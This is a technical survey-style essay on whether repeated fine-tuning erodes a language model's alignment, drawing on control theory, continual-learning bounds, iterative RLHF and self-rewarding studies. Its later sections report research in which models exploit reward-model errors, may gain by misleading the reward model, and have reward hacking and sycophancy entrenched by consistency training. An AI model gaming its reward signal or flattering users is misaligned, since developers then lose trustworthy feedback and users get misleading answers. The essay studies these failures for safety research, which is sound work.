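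The connection to ILC is direct. Let the loss in round k be ½(x − r(k))², where x is the learner's choice and r(k) is the target. One gradient step with learning rate a changes x by a times the error, which gives the same formula for e(k+1) as before. Let P be the path length, the total distance that the target travels. For a up to 1, adding up the errors over all rounds gives

sum of |e(k)| ≤ ( |e(1)| + P ) / a.

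With a first error of 8 and a = 0.5, the total error is at most 16 + 2P. If the target jumps once by 10 points and otherwise stays still, the jump adds at most 20 points to the total, however many rounds follow, so the average error approaches zero. If the target moves by δ every round, the average error approaches δ/a, as before.

Zinkevich proved a general result of this kind in 2003 for gradient descent on convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. His limit on dynamic regret has two parts. One grows with P, the total distance the target travels, divided by the learning rate, and the other grows with the learning rate times T, the number of rounds. With a learning rate that balances the two, regret grows no faster than √(T(1 + P)). Over 100 rounds, this limit is five times as high for a target that travels 99 units as for one that travels 3.

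Besbes, Gur and Zeevi showed in 2015 that when a learner sees only noisy gradients of convex losses, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total amount by which the loss functions themselves change. The average regret per round therefore grows as the cube root of V/T, so halving it requires an environment that changes an eighth as much per round. Their method restarts the learner at intervals so that outdated rounds stop influencing it, and choosing the interval requires an estimate of V.

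*A Regret Minimization Approach to Iterative Learning Control* (2021) applies regret minimization to ILC. These results don't transfer directly to language models because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Dynamic regret also counts only the current round's loss, so a model that learned each new dataset and forgot all the earlier ones could have low dynamic regret. A developer would therefore have to include the alignment tests in every round's loss.

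### Proposals to apply control theory to alignment

Several researchers have suggested treating alignment as a control problem. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research relies too much on observations of particular models and should adopt the formal methods of control theory. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from the hardware up to society, and asks what one can measure and control at each. A toy model connects the layer for training with the layer for behaviour:

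w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t).

Here w is the model's weights, u is the update, ξ is random noise from training, y is a measured safety score and v is measurement noise. Perrier proposes using standard methods for linear systems to choose u and a Kalman filter to estimate how the weights affect the score.

Errors carry over in this case too, so correction can keep the safety score near its target even though the noise never repeats. But the noise in the toy model averages to zero, whereas the drift in most fine-tuning experiments tended to make models less safe. Steady drift in one direction leaves a lasting error, as the δ/a limit shows, unless the controller also learns to anticipate it.

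*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as either keeping a model within safe limits or making it follow a desired path. The language model is the system under control, and a reward model supplies the feedback. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) likewise describes training on human preferences as a closed loop, in which feedback on a model's outputs guides its later behaviour. It also covers attempts to analyse how far outside inputs can steer a language model.

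*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies feedback to a model's internal activations. Correcting the weights between rounds of fine-tuning is a different problem, but steering might also help there by limiting bad behaviour until the next round of training.

#### Where the analogy fails

Correcting one behaviour of a language model can disturb another. Suppose a model's refusal rate is 8 percentage points too low on harmful requests and 8 points too high on harmless ones. Adding refusals to the data raises the rate on harmful requests by 4 points, but also raises it on harmless ones by 6.4. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests lowers the rate on those requests by 4 points, but also lowers it on harmful ones by 6.4. Either correction alone would halve its target error. Together they increase both errors to 10.4 points, and repeating them in the next round, scaled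 to the new errors, increases both to 13.5.

For several behaviours, the number 1 − a becomes a matrix that includes these side effects. In a linear system that repeats exactly, Meng and Zhang prove that the error goes to zero if and only if every eigenvalue of the matrix has an absolute value below 1. The matrix in the example has an eigenvalue of 1.3, so it fails the condition. To check the condition, a developer would have to measure the effect of every correction on every behaviour, which means 225 measurements for 15 behaviours and 15 kinds of correction.

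Even then, the tests would reveal little about the weights. Perrier acknowledges that the state of a model in training has many dimensions and is only partly observable. In the toy model, a change in the weights at right angles to c has no effect on the safety score, so measuring the score more often would not reveal it. Such a change could still affect a behaviour that nobody tested.

How a fine-tuned model responds to corrections is also unknown and may change. ILC can cope with an inaccurate model of a machine because it measures the error on the real machine and uses the model only to choose the correction. *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control* (2021) describes this combination of real trials and approximate models. According to the lecture notes *Iterative Learning Control*, this method gets close to a local optimum if the model is accurate enough, but in practice tends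 to oscillate around it.

Fine-tuning could make it hard to stay within that tolerance. In the theory of rebound and driving forces, the effect of a training step on a model's alignment score S is proportional to S(1 − S), which is 0.0099 at S = 0.99 and 0.25 at S = 0.5. All else being equal, the same correction would be about 25 times as strong in the less aligned model. If a developer had set a to 0.1 for a model that almost always refused harmful requests, the correction's strength would rise to about 2.5 once the refusal rate had fallen to half. Corrections based on the original alignment training could also overshoot because of rehearsal priming.

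Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne (2006) describe a more basic difference in *A Learning-Based Method for High-Performance Tracking Control*. Iterative learning control adjusts the command given to a machine and leaves the machine as it is, while training a neural network changes the network's own parameters. They warn that large networks need a lot of training data and that fast convergence may be hard to guarantee. A developer who adjusts the number of refusals in the training data is still changing an input, but each correction also changes the model that the next correction will act on.

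### Has anyone tried it on a language model?

Nobody appears to have applied ILC to fine-tuning language models. One of the closest studies, *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), uses a different control method to help models that write robot code learn from people's feedback. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of their model, used them to collect new data, and fine-tuned again. The second round lowered success rates on test tasks by 4.7% and 1.9%. The researchers suggest that the new data were too similar to the old to make much difference. The second round didn't correct the models in proportion to a measured error, so the result doesn't show whether ILC would work.

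A developer could test this idea by fine-tuning copies of an aligned model on the same dataset with 0, 100, 200 and 400 refusals mixed in, to see how strongly refusal rates respond and whether the response is close to linear. Repeating the test on a model that had already drifted would show whether the response changes. The developer could then fine-tune on a sequence of different datasets, setting the number of refusals in each round in proportion to the last measured error, and compare the result with replay that spreads the same total evenly across rounds. If proportional correction did no better, measuring the error after each round would help detect drift but not decide how much alignment data to add.

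## Can earlier behaviour survive if no task ever returns?

Earlier behaviour can survive in a simplified mathematical model of learning. If tasks arrive in random order and one set of weights could solve them all, the average error on earlier tasks shrinks towards zero even when each task comes only once. But this guarantee applies only to the average over all tasks. Alignment is just one of those tasks, so a model can lose much of its alignment while the average error stays low.

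### Fitting a task as a projection

The simplified model is continual linear regression. A linear model multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is w·x. A task is a table of inputs X and a list of targets y, and the weights w solve it if Xw = y. If the model has more weights than the task has independent examples, infinitely many settings of the weights solve it, and together they form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set.

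Evron and colleagues analysed this setting in 2022. They assumed that at least one point, w*, solves every task, and that training on each task continues until its error is zero. Gradient descent then stops at the solution nearest to where it started. Every gradient is a combination of the task's own inputs, so training moves the weights straight towards the set of solutions and never sideways along it. Mathematicians call such a move a projection. For a task with one example, a whole round of training amounts to

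w_new = w + x (y − w·x) / ‖x‖².

Stefan Kaczmarz proposed the same step in 1937 to solve systems of equations one equation at a time. In *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, Dereziński and Dong (2026) describe it as the oldest published example of stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods that developers use to train language models.

By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − ‖w_new − w‖².

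So no round of training moves the weights further from w*, whatever the task. The model can still forget earlier tasks, because the weights can leave one task's solutions while moving towards another's.

### Two tasks at 45 degrees

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Task 1 has the input (0, 1) and the target 0, so its solutions are the points where w₂ = 0. Task 2 has the input (1, −1) and the target 0, so its solutions are the points where w₁ = w₂. The two lines cross at 45 degrees at (0, 0), the only point that solves both tasks.

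Suppose the weights after training on task 1 are (4, 0), at a distance c = 4 from the joint solution. Training on task 2 moves them to (2, 2), which raises the error on task 1 from 0 to 2, or c/2. One more pass over both tasks takes the weights to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1), which cuts the error on task 1 to c/4. Each further pass halves it.

If the lines cross at an angle θ, the error on task 1 after n passes over both tasks is c · sin θ · (cos θ)^(2n−1). The table gives this error for three angles.

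| Angle | 1 pass | 2 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.171c | 0.166c | 0.130c |
| 45° | 0.500c | 0.250c | 0.001c |
| 80° | 0.171c | 0.005c | Almost 0 |

After one pass, tasks at an intermediate angle interfere most. Nearly parallel tasks cause little forgetting at first, but repeating the tasks reduces it very slowly because each projection barely changes the weights.

Training on other tasks can also undo some of the damage by chance. Suppose the weights are at (2, 2) and a third task is solved whenever w₂ is half of w₁. Training on it moves the weights to (2.4, 1.2), so the error on task 1 falls from 2 to 1.2. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw something similar in language models when a final round of training on code lowered the attack success rate.

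### Orders that never stop forgetting

If no task returns, the order of the tasks can make forgetting almost total. Suppose that after task 1, each new task's line is turned 9 degrees further in the same direction. Each projection multiplies the distance to the joint solution by cos 9°, or 0.988, so ten new tasks reduce it only from c to 0.88c. The tenth new line is at a right angle to task 1's line, so all of the remaining distance counts as error on task 1. With 100 new tasks and turns of 0.9 degrees, the error is 0.99c.

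If training had gone straight from task 1 to the last task, the projection would have landed exactly on the joint solution, with no forgetting. The gradual change causes the forgetting. Each new task is so similar to the previous one that the model learns almost nothing about the joint solution from it, but the small turns from one task to the next add up.

In this example, the error is smaller on the later tasks than on the first. To make the average error large as well, Evron and colleagues placed most of the tasks close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last. They proved that for k tasks, each seen once, the average error can come within about 1/√k of its maximum, so the worst case gets worse as tasks are added.

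This result matters for live data, which often change gradually. Alignment training always comes at the start of such a stream, the worst position in the example.

### Orders that repeat

Evron and colleagues also proved that forgetting approaches zero if a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle. With T tasks and k rounds, the average error is at most T²/√k of its maximum once k exceeds T². With ten tasks, this bound falls below the maximum only after 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 full cycles. They also found examples in which forgetting is at least about T²/(65k), so worst-case forgetting does depend on the square of the number of tasks.

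Drawing each task at random from the same set, with repeats allowed, removes the T² factor. The 2022 bound for this case is 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent examples per task. That bound is useless for a model with billions of weights and a few thousand examples per task, and it didn't establish whether larger models actually forget more.

### Random order can replace repetition

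In 2025, Evron and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of weights. They also proved the first such result for when each task appears only once. If T tasks arrive in random order, expected forgetting falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4).

Pythagoras's theorem helps to explain why a random order works. The squares of the distances that the weights move in each round add up to no more than the square of their starting distance from w*, so after many rounds most new tasks barely change the weights. This is true in any order, but with the slowly turning lines, the next task resembles only the most recent ones. In a random order, the next task is drawn at random from the same collection as the earlier tasks, so a model that already does well on a typical new task must also do well on most old ones.

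This argument limits the error averaged over all rounds of training, but a developer keeps only the last model. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) addresses this by comparing a training run with a copy that skips some rounds. If the tasks are independent draws, the shortened run is statistically the same as the original run at an earlier stage. After the skipped rounds, both runs train on the same tasks, and projecting two points onto the same set never moves them further apart. The expected error therefore can't change much from one stage to the next, so the last model can't be much worse than the average one.

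#### Better rates

The T^(−1/4) rate is slow, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many tasks. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved it to 1/√T. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting bound as 13/√T of the maximum, whether or not tasks repeat.

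Dereziński and Dong then reached 1/T for independent draws with the help of two AI models. Gemini Deep Think suggested a connection with functional analysis, and ChatGPT Pro used it to complete the proof. Schliserman and Koren later found a simpler proof that also covers other step sizes.

*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can do better than 1/T in the worst case. After k random draws, some tasks may not have come up yet, and a model can't be expected to solve those.

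The best rate, 1/T, applies to some streams in which no task returns, as long as the tasks are drawn independently from a source that stays the same. Schliserman and Koren allow any distribution of tasks, including one with infinitely many, where the chance of an exact repeat can be zero.

#### Training less on each task

Levinstein and colleagues obtained nearly the same rate by training less on each task. In one version, they added a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w_last‖², for moving away from the previous round's final weights. In another, they limited the number of gradient steps.

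For k rounds, the recommended strength of the penalty on changing the weights is λ = R²(ln k − 1), where R measures the scale of the data. Each round then moves the weights at most 1/ln k of the way to the new task's solutions, or about 22% for 100 rounds. The expected error falls as (ln k)/k, even when each task appears only once, in random order. If tasks are drawn independently, strengthening the penalty from round to round removes the ln k factor, so the expected error falls as 1/k.

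The penalty helps by limiting how much one unusual task can undo what the model learned from the others. It also keeps the model from fully learning a new task in that task's round. Neither the penalty nor the proximal term in Lisa pulls the weights back to the aligned model.

#### How many tasks the bounds require

The table expresses each bound as a percentage of the largest possible average error. A bound above 100% rules nothing out.

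| Result | Order | Bound falls below 100% after | Bound at 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | Random, each task once | 38,417 tasks | Above 100% |
| Attia and colleagues | Random, each task once | 169 tasks | 41% |
| Levinstein and colleagues, fixed penalty | Independent draws | 35 tasks | 6.9% |
| Schliserman and Koren | Independent draws | 20 tasks | 2% |

These are worst-case limits, and actual forgetting may be much lower. Still, a company that fine-tuned its model once a week would need more than three years to reach 169 tasks. None of the language model experiments that tracked refusals went beyond five rounds, so even the strongest bound puts no limit on forgetting in them. The steady decline Guo and colleagues saw over five rounds therefore doesn't contradict the theory.

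### Choosing the next task greedily

A developer with a backlog of datasets could choose their order instead of randomizing it. Each projection brings the weights closer to w* by an amount that depends on how far they move, so an obvious policy is to pick the task that requires the largest move. A simpler version picks the task on which the model currently has the largest error. Tsipory and colleagues studied both greedy orders.

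In their experiments, greedy orders beat random ones. One test used 50 regression tasks with random data. Another divided the classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 50 two-class tasks. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network, with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Greedy ordering still worked well when they estimated the errors from 1% of the data.

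However, a greedy order can fail badly if each task comes only once. Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections of T = d − 1 tasks, where d is the number of weights, for which a greedy order leaves a final average error of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d) of the maximum. With 999 tasks and 1,000 weights, that is about 12%, and this lower bound rises toward 12.5% as d grows. If the same tasks came in a random order, the expected error would shrink as their number grew.

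The failure can arise because a greedy order uses up the most dissimilar tasks early. If the developer can return to earlier tasks, they can always pick the one with the largest remaining error, and the average error then falls at least as fast as k^(−1/3). Without repetition, Tsipory and colleagues suggest starting with a greedy order and switching to a random one once the moves become small. This hybrid keeps the guarantee for random orders and did better than a purely random order in their test.

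If no dataset will return, shuffling is the safer choice for a developer with a backlog of datasets. But developers can't shuffle datasets that haven't arrived yet, so neither policy is fully available for a live stream.

### Does a good average protect alignment?

If alignment is one of T tasks, a bound on the average error does little to protect it. If the average error over 1,000 tasks is 2% of the maximum, as in the last row of the table, every task could have a 2% error, but the model could also have completely forgotten 20 tasks, including alignment, and remembered the other 980 perfectly.

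Even if the bound on average forgetting over T tasks falls as 1/T, the total need not fall, so the bound allows one task to be completely forgotten however many tasks there are.

The two-weight example shows how this can happen. Suppose task 1 is alignment and the weights start at (4, 0). The later datasets contain different examples but share the same solutions, the points where w₁ = w₂. The first of these datasets moves the weights to (2, 2), and the rest don't move them. The error on alignment stays at 2, while the error on every other task is zero. The average squared error is 0.04 over 100 tasks and 0.004 over 1,000, so it falls at the best possible rate even though the model never recovers its alignment.

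Putting alignment training at a random point in the sequence would not solve the problem, since the next dataset would undo part of it unless alignment came last. A random order protects tasks on average, but that average may not hold for alignment, which may be quite unlike the other tasks.

One guarantee applies to alignment alone, whatever order the tasks come in. Let w* be the point nearest the aligned weights that solves alignment and all the later tasks, and let c be its distance from those weights. Training never moves the weights further from w*, so they always stay within c of a solution to alignment. If the new data require little change, c is small and so is the possible drift. But nobody knows how large c is for a language model, and it can grow as more datasets arrive.

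#### What repetition adds

If a fixed number of tasks keeps returning, a falling average error eventually limits the error on every one of them. Suppose a developer draws one of ten tasks at random 1,000 times. By Schliserman and Koren's result, the expected average error over the ten is at most 0.9% of the maximum, so the expected error on any one task is at most ten times that, or 9%. If no task repeats, the number of tasks grows as fast as the number of rounds, so the same calculation never gives a useful limit for one task.

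Aligned behaviour may survive if only the alignment task returns, as it does when a developer replays stored examples. Suppose a developer retrains on alignment data in a randomly chosen tenth of the rounds and on a new task from a stable source in each remaining round. The same theorem covers this mixture, so the expected average error after k rounds is at most 9/k of the maximum. Alignment makes up a tenth of that average, so its expected error is at most 90/k of the maximum. This bound is 9% after 1,000 rounds, but it gives no information in the first 90 rounds because it is at least 100%.

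#### Average and maximum forgetting in classification

Refusing or complying is a choice between two classes, so classification may be a closer analogy than regression. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) studied linear two-class models, assuming that one set of weights could classify every example correctly. With a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights, training again amounts to a series of projections, but onto regions with flat sides.

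In one sequence of single-example tasks, both the average error on earlier tasks and the worst error on any one of them appeared to approach their maximum as the number of tasks grew, even though a single set of weights could solve every task. When tasks returned in a cycle or at random, the weights converged to such a joint solution, so the worst error also went to zero.

Schliserman and Koren's bound for random draws also covers this case, but with much larger constants and a logarithmic factor. It falls below the maximum only after about 34,000 tasks, and it again limits only the average.

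### Which assumptions fail in a live stream?

#### A joint solution

The assumption that one set of weights can solve every task is fairly plausible for harmless data. A large model can learn to solve maths problems, answer medical questions and refuse dangerous requests. But the assumption fails when two datasets give different answers to the same question, for instance because a company changed its refund policy. Evron and colleagues note that forgetting the older task may be useful in such cases.

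Suppose a single number describes how a model responds to some borderline requests, with 0 for refusing and 1 for complying. Half of the datasets teach the model to refuse these requests and half teach it to comply. If each round trains to completion, the number ends at 0 or 1 depending on the latest dataset, however many rounds there are. If each round moves the number only a tenth of the way to the new answer, it fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

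Schliserman and Koren prove a general version of this result. They bound the excess error, which is the error above that of the best compromise between tasks. When tasks conflict, the bound contains an extra term that depends on how strongly they conflict. With a constant step size, this term doesn't shrink as the number of tasks, T, grows. Choosing a smaller step size for a longer stream makes the excess error fall roughly as 1/√T.

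For alignment, however, the best compromise may be unacceptable. A model that refuses only some dangerous requests may minimise its average disagreement with the datasets, but its developer wanted it to refuse them all. Changing the step size can't correct this, because the data stream as a whole doesn't favour the desired behaviour.

#### Random order

This is the assumption that a live stream is most likely to break. Data arrive in the order events happen, and Evron and colleagues point out that real tasks often change gradually. A developer could collect a year's datasets and shuffle them before training, but the model would be out of date for most of the year. Shuffling within each month would randomise the order of that month's datasets but leave the slower change from month to month.

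#### A linear model

Researchers often justify linear models by arguing that a very wide neural network behaves almost linearly if its weights barely move during training. Each example's influence on other answers then stays nearly constant. Fine-tuning may come close to this when the learning rate is low and the training is short. The linear approximation is poor if training substantially changes the network's internal representations, as SFT did in the experiments by Elcock and colleagues.

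Evron and colleagues found that penalties based on Fisher information, like the one in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), can prevent forgetting in linear regression but can fail to do so in linear classification. So a method that provably works in one linear setting may not work in another, let alone in a language model.

Theorists have begun to study deep networks directly, as in *Convergence of continual learning in homogeneous deep networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026). In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Standard language models don't have this property exactly, so results for homogeneous networks would not automatically apply to them.

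#### Shuffled tests can mislead

Random order can also make a correction method look better than it is. Evron and colleagues cite an experiment by Lesort and colleagues in which each task contained a random selection of image classes. The model forgot less as the number of tasks grew, even though its training included nothing to prevent forgetting. If a test shuffles its tasks like this, a developer could credit a method with protection that came from the shuffling. A test for live use should therefore include a long, gradually changing stream with alignment training at the start, and report alignment error separately from average error.

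## What happens when the target moves or the correcting signal depends on the model?

A developer can follow a moving target if the people responsible decide on the new target and the developer measures each model against it. Correction is less reliable when its signal comes from the model's own outputs, or from users' immediate reactions to them, because the signal can shift in the same direction as the fault. In experiments, restarting each round from the original model has mostly kept such faults from growing. But tests always miss some faults, and these can build up over many updates.

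### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

In control theory, correction lags behind a steadily moving target. Preference training adds another difficulty, because people usually want the model to keep its old behaviour while learning the new. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem lifelong alignment. A model receives successive sets of preference pairs, and after each round it should satisfy both the newest preferences and all the earlier ones.

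The method starts with replay. The training program stores a fifth of each round's pairs and mixes the stored pairs into the next round. The store has a fixed size, and when it is full, the program deletes the oldest pairs.

In place of DPO's loss, −log σ(r), where r compares the model's preference for the better answer with the reference model's, LifeAlign minimises

−(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r),

which Li and colleagues call focalized preference optimisation. The extra factor shrinks as r grows, so pairs that the model has already learned have little effect. Compared with DPO's gradient, the new one is about 1.2 times as large at r = −2, where the model favours the wrong answer, and only 0.04 times as large at r = 2. Li and colleagues describe the effect on new pairs as nearly identical to DPO's. But a new pair starts near r = 0 if the model still resembles the reference, and there the gradient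 is 40% smaller.

After each round, the program edits the LoRA update before adding it to the model:

1. It finds the main directions of the update and drops the weakest, keeping at least 90% of the update's squared size.
2. It splits the remainder into a part that lies along earlier rounds' updates and a part at right angles to them.
3. It halves the part along the earlier updates and adds the result to the model's weights.

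For example, if all earlier updates lay along the first axis, a new update of (4, 3) would become (2, 3). O-LoRA discourages overlap with earlier updates during training, whereas LifeAlign reduces it afterwards.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets, which covered instruction following, question answering, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness, in that order. Another language model graded the answers. The table's middle column shows the average change in a task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence.

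| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| O-LoRA | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| A separate model for each task | – | 54.8 |
| All six tasks at once | – | 57.0 |

LifeAlign matched a model trained on all the data together, which is about the best result to expect from a sequential method. Most of the gain came from editing the updates. Adding only that step to replay raised the final score from 49.1 to 55.6, while adding only the new loss raised it to 51.8. With the tasks in reverse order, LifeAlign still raised scores on earlier tasks by 0.5 points, while under replay they fell by 3.4. Its advantage over replay was much smaller on Mistral-7B, where LifeAlign finished at 60.1 and replay at 59.4.

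These results are weaker evidence about refusals than a reader might expect from the dataset names, because the scores measure answer quality and not attack success rate. The third and fifth datasets both teach harmlessness, so the most safety-relevant preferences came back partway through the stream. The store also deletes its oldest pairs first, so in a longer stream it would lose the original alignment data before anything else.

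An earlier method protects each old task separately. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, calculate the ideal model for each round, which is the previous model with every answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. For a sample of old prompts, they store how this ideal model divides its probability among the available answers. In later rounds, the training program measures how far the current model departs from the stored values for each old task i, subtracts a permitted amount, and calls the result J_i. It then updates a penalty weight λ_i by the rule

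ln λ_i ← ln λ_i + α λ_i J_i,

where α is a learning rate. The penalty for a task grows while the model is outside the permitted range and shrinks once it is back inside. This is correction in response to a measured error, carried out during training instead of between rounds.

### Telling a change of target from drift

Both methods assume that old preferences remain valid. Suppose a bank trains its model to refuse questions about individual shares, and a year later its lawyers allow such questions. The stored pairs still favour refusing, while the new pairs favour answering. If there are five new pairs for every stored one on the same question, DPO's loss is lowest when σ(r) = 5/6 in favour of answering, so the old pairs still limit how strongly the model learns to prefer answering. With equal numbers, the loss is lowest at r = 0, and the training teaches no preference. The developer has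 to delete the outdated pairs. In *COPR*, where each old task has its own penalty, the developer could remove the one for the withdrawn rule.

Someone has to decide which pairs are outdated, because neither the data nor the model's behaviour can show this. A model that starts answering questions about shares looks the same whether the lawyers approved the change or a batch of finance data caused it. The two cases differ in whether the people responsible for the model's behaviour chose the change.

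A developer can make this distinction testable by writing down the intended behaviour, recording every revision before the training round that implements it, and marking which test answers each revision changes. Suppose a revision changes the correct answers to 40 of the 500 requests in a test, and after training the model departs from the old standard on 50 more requests than before. If 38 of those 50 are among the 40, the revision accounts for them, and the other 12 are drift. The model still follows the old rule on the remaining two of the 40, which is a different kind of error because it has not yet learned the change.

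The order matters because a developer who writes the revision after seeing the results can relabel any drift as intended. Users' ratings are also weak evidence that the target has changed. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that people's preferences may move towards a model's existing tendencies as they use it. Their ratings would then partly reflect the model's earlier behaviour.

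### When the reward model learns from the model it corrects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during training. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model learns to exploit them. In iterative RLHF, developers therefore periodically retrain the reward model on comparisons of the language model's latest answers. The retraining is meant to correct the mistakes, but it also lets the language model influence the signal that will correct it next.

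Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the language model moves first and the reward model responds. Let θ be the language model's weights, φ*(θ) the weights of a reward model fully retrained on its answers, and J the average reward minus a KL penalty. The chain rule gives the true effect of a change in θ:

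dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, is the effect that passes through the retrained reward model. They show that including it is equivalent to replacing the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x with

r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩.

Here I(x, y) is the direction in which training on this answer would move the reward model's weights, and ḡ is the direction that would raise the average reward for the language model's answers. An answer therefore loses credit if training the reward model on it would lower that average.

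They argue that without the steering term, the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors, so both models get steadily worse. They call this alignment collapse. Springer and colleagues had used the same term for a different process, in which training paths bend towards sensitive weights.

Retraining can reinforce an error even though people would give the overrated answers low ratings. Further experiments by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the reward model is too small to represent people's true preferences. Collapse was particularly likely in that case, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard iterative RLHF. When a reward model that is too small is retrained, it may only exchange one error for another, which the language model can then exploit.

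#### The proposed correction

The exact steering term requires the inverse of an enormous matrix, so Gauthier and colleagues use a simpler version. If U is the answer's true value and the reward model trains on squared error, the correction becomes

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the reward model's weights and γ sets the strength. Suppose answer A has a reward of 8 but a true value of 5, and answer B has a reward and a true value of 7. With γ = 0.5 and a squared gradient length of 1 for both, A's score falls to 6.5 while B's stays at 7, so training favours B. They call the method foresighted policy optimisation. It shares the initials FPO with LifeAlign's loss but has nothing else to do with it.

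The simplified term saves computation and is also closer to what a developer wants, because it penalises only overrating. The exact term also rewards answers that would make the reward model give higher scores in future, whether or not those scores are deserved. In principle, a language model that accounts for its effect on future scores could gain by misleading the reward model.

It also needs the true value U, which is normally unknown. A developer who knew U for every answer could train on it directly and wouldn't need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a lookahead version, which estimates the error from the change in scores between the reward model's last two versions. If the score for an answer has just dropped from 9 to 8, the answer was probably overrated. When both versions of the reward model overrate an answer equally, the estimate is zero and there is no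 correction.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 iterations. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judges, and in each iteration the program chose the best of eight candidate answers to train on. Another model compared answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version with access to the stand-in judge's preferences won 440 comparisons against standard iterative RLHF and lost 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The lookahead version won 242 and lost 201, or 54.6%, with 374 ties.

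The lookahead result is the one relevant to a real developer, but it is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, which could easily be larger. The comparisons also show only that the alternatives did somewhat better than standard training, not that standard training collapsed in the language model. A small simulation with a known ideal answer gives clearer evidence of collapse, because standard training approached the ideal and then moved away from it. The corrected version in that simulation had access to the true values.

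### Can a model reward itself?

In self-rewarding, a language model writes answers, scores them without a separate judge, trains on the scores, and repeats. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a version in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it.

In this version, each round raises the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is true or false. With a KL penalty against the previous round's model, perfect training raises every answer's probability to the same power, which is above 1, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the power is 2 and the model starts with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two answers, the larger probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds.

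Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs of answers in each, they show that the share of failures is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its favourite answer to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. κ₀ is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the starting model gives its favourite. If p is always 0.01, κ₀ is 100.

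The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero, that the KL penalty is weak enough, and that the class of models being trained contains the ideal solution to each round's problem. Fu and colleagues emphasise the κ₀ term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

Their definitions undercut that conclusion. The lowest probability c covers the starting model too, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the term with κ₀ is at most 1/√c. Any number of later rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. The confidence that repetition is supposed to create is already built into the bound before training starts.

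Even a much stronger bound would concern the model's confidence, not its alignment, so a model that confidently agrees with its users' mistakes would still satisfy the theorem. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit any outside preference.

#### Consistency can strengthen a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to be faulty, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. One method generated three answers and kept the one the model gave the highest average log-probability, a criterion much like the reward that Fu and colleagues analyse.

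How often the methods worked depended on the fault. Some methods reduced reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) in 80% of runs, and some reduced emergent misalignment in about 75%. But no method reduced sycophancy in more than 42% of runs, and the worst did so in 12%. Sycophancy got stronger in most of the runs where it wasn't reduced.

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and that choosing from more candidates increases it further. Both effects reverse if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned. For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic. If these always score highest, the top-scoring answer of three is sycophantic 66% of the time, compared with 3% if they always score lowest.

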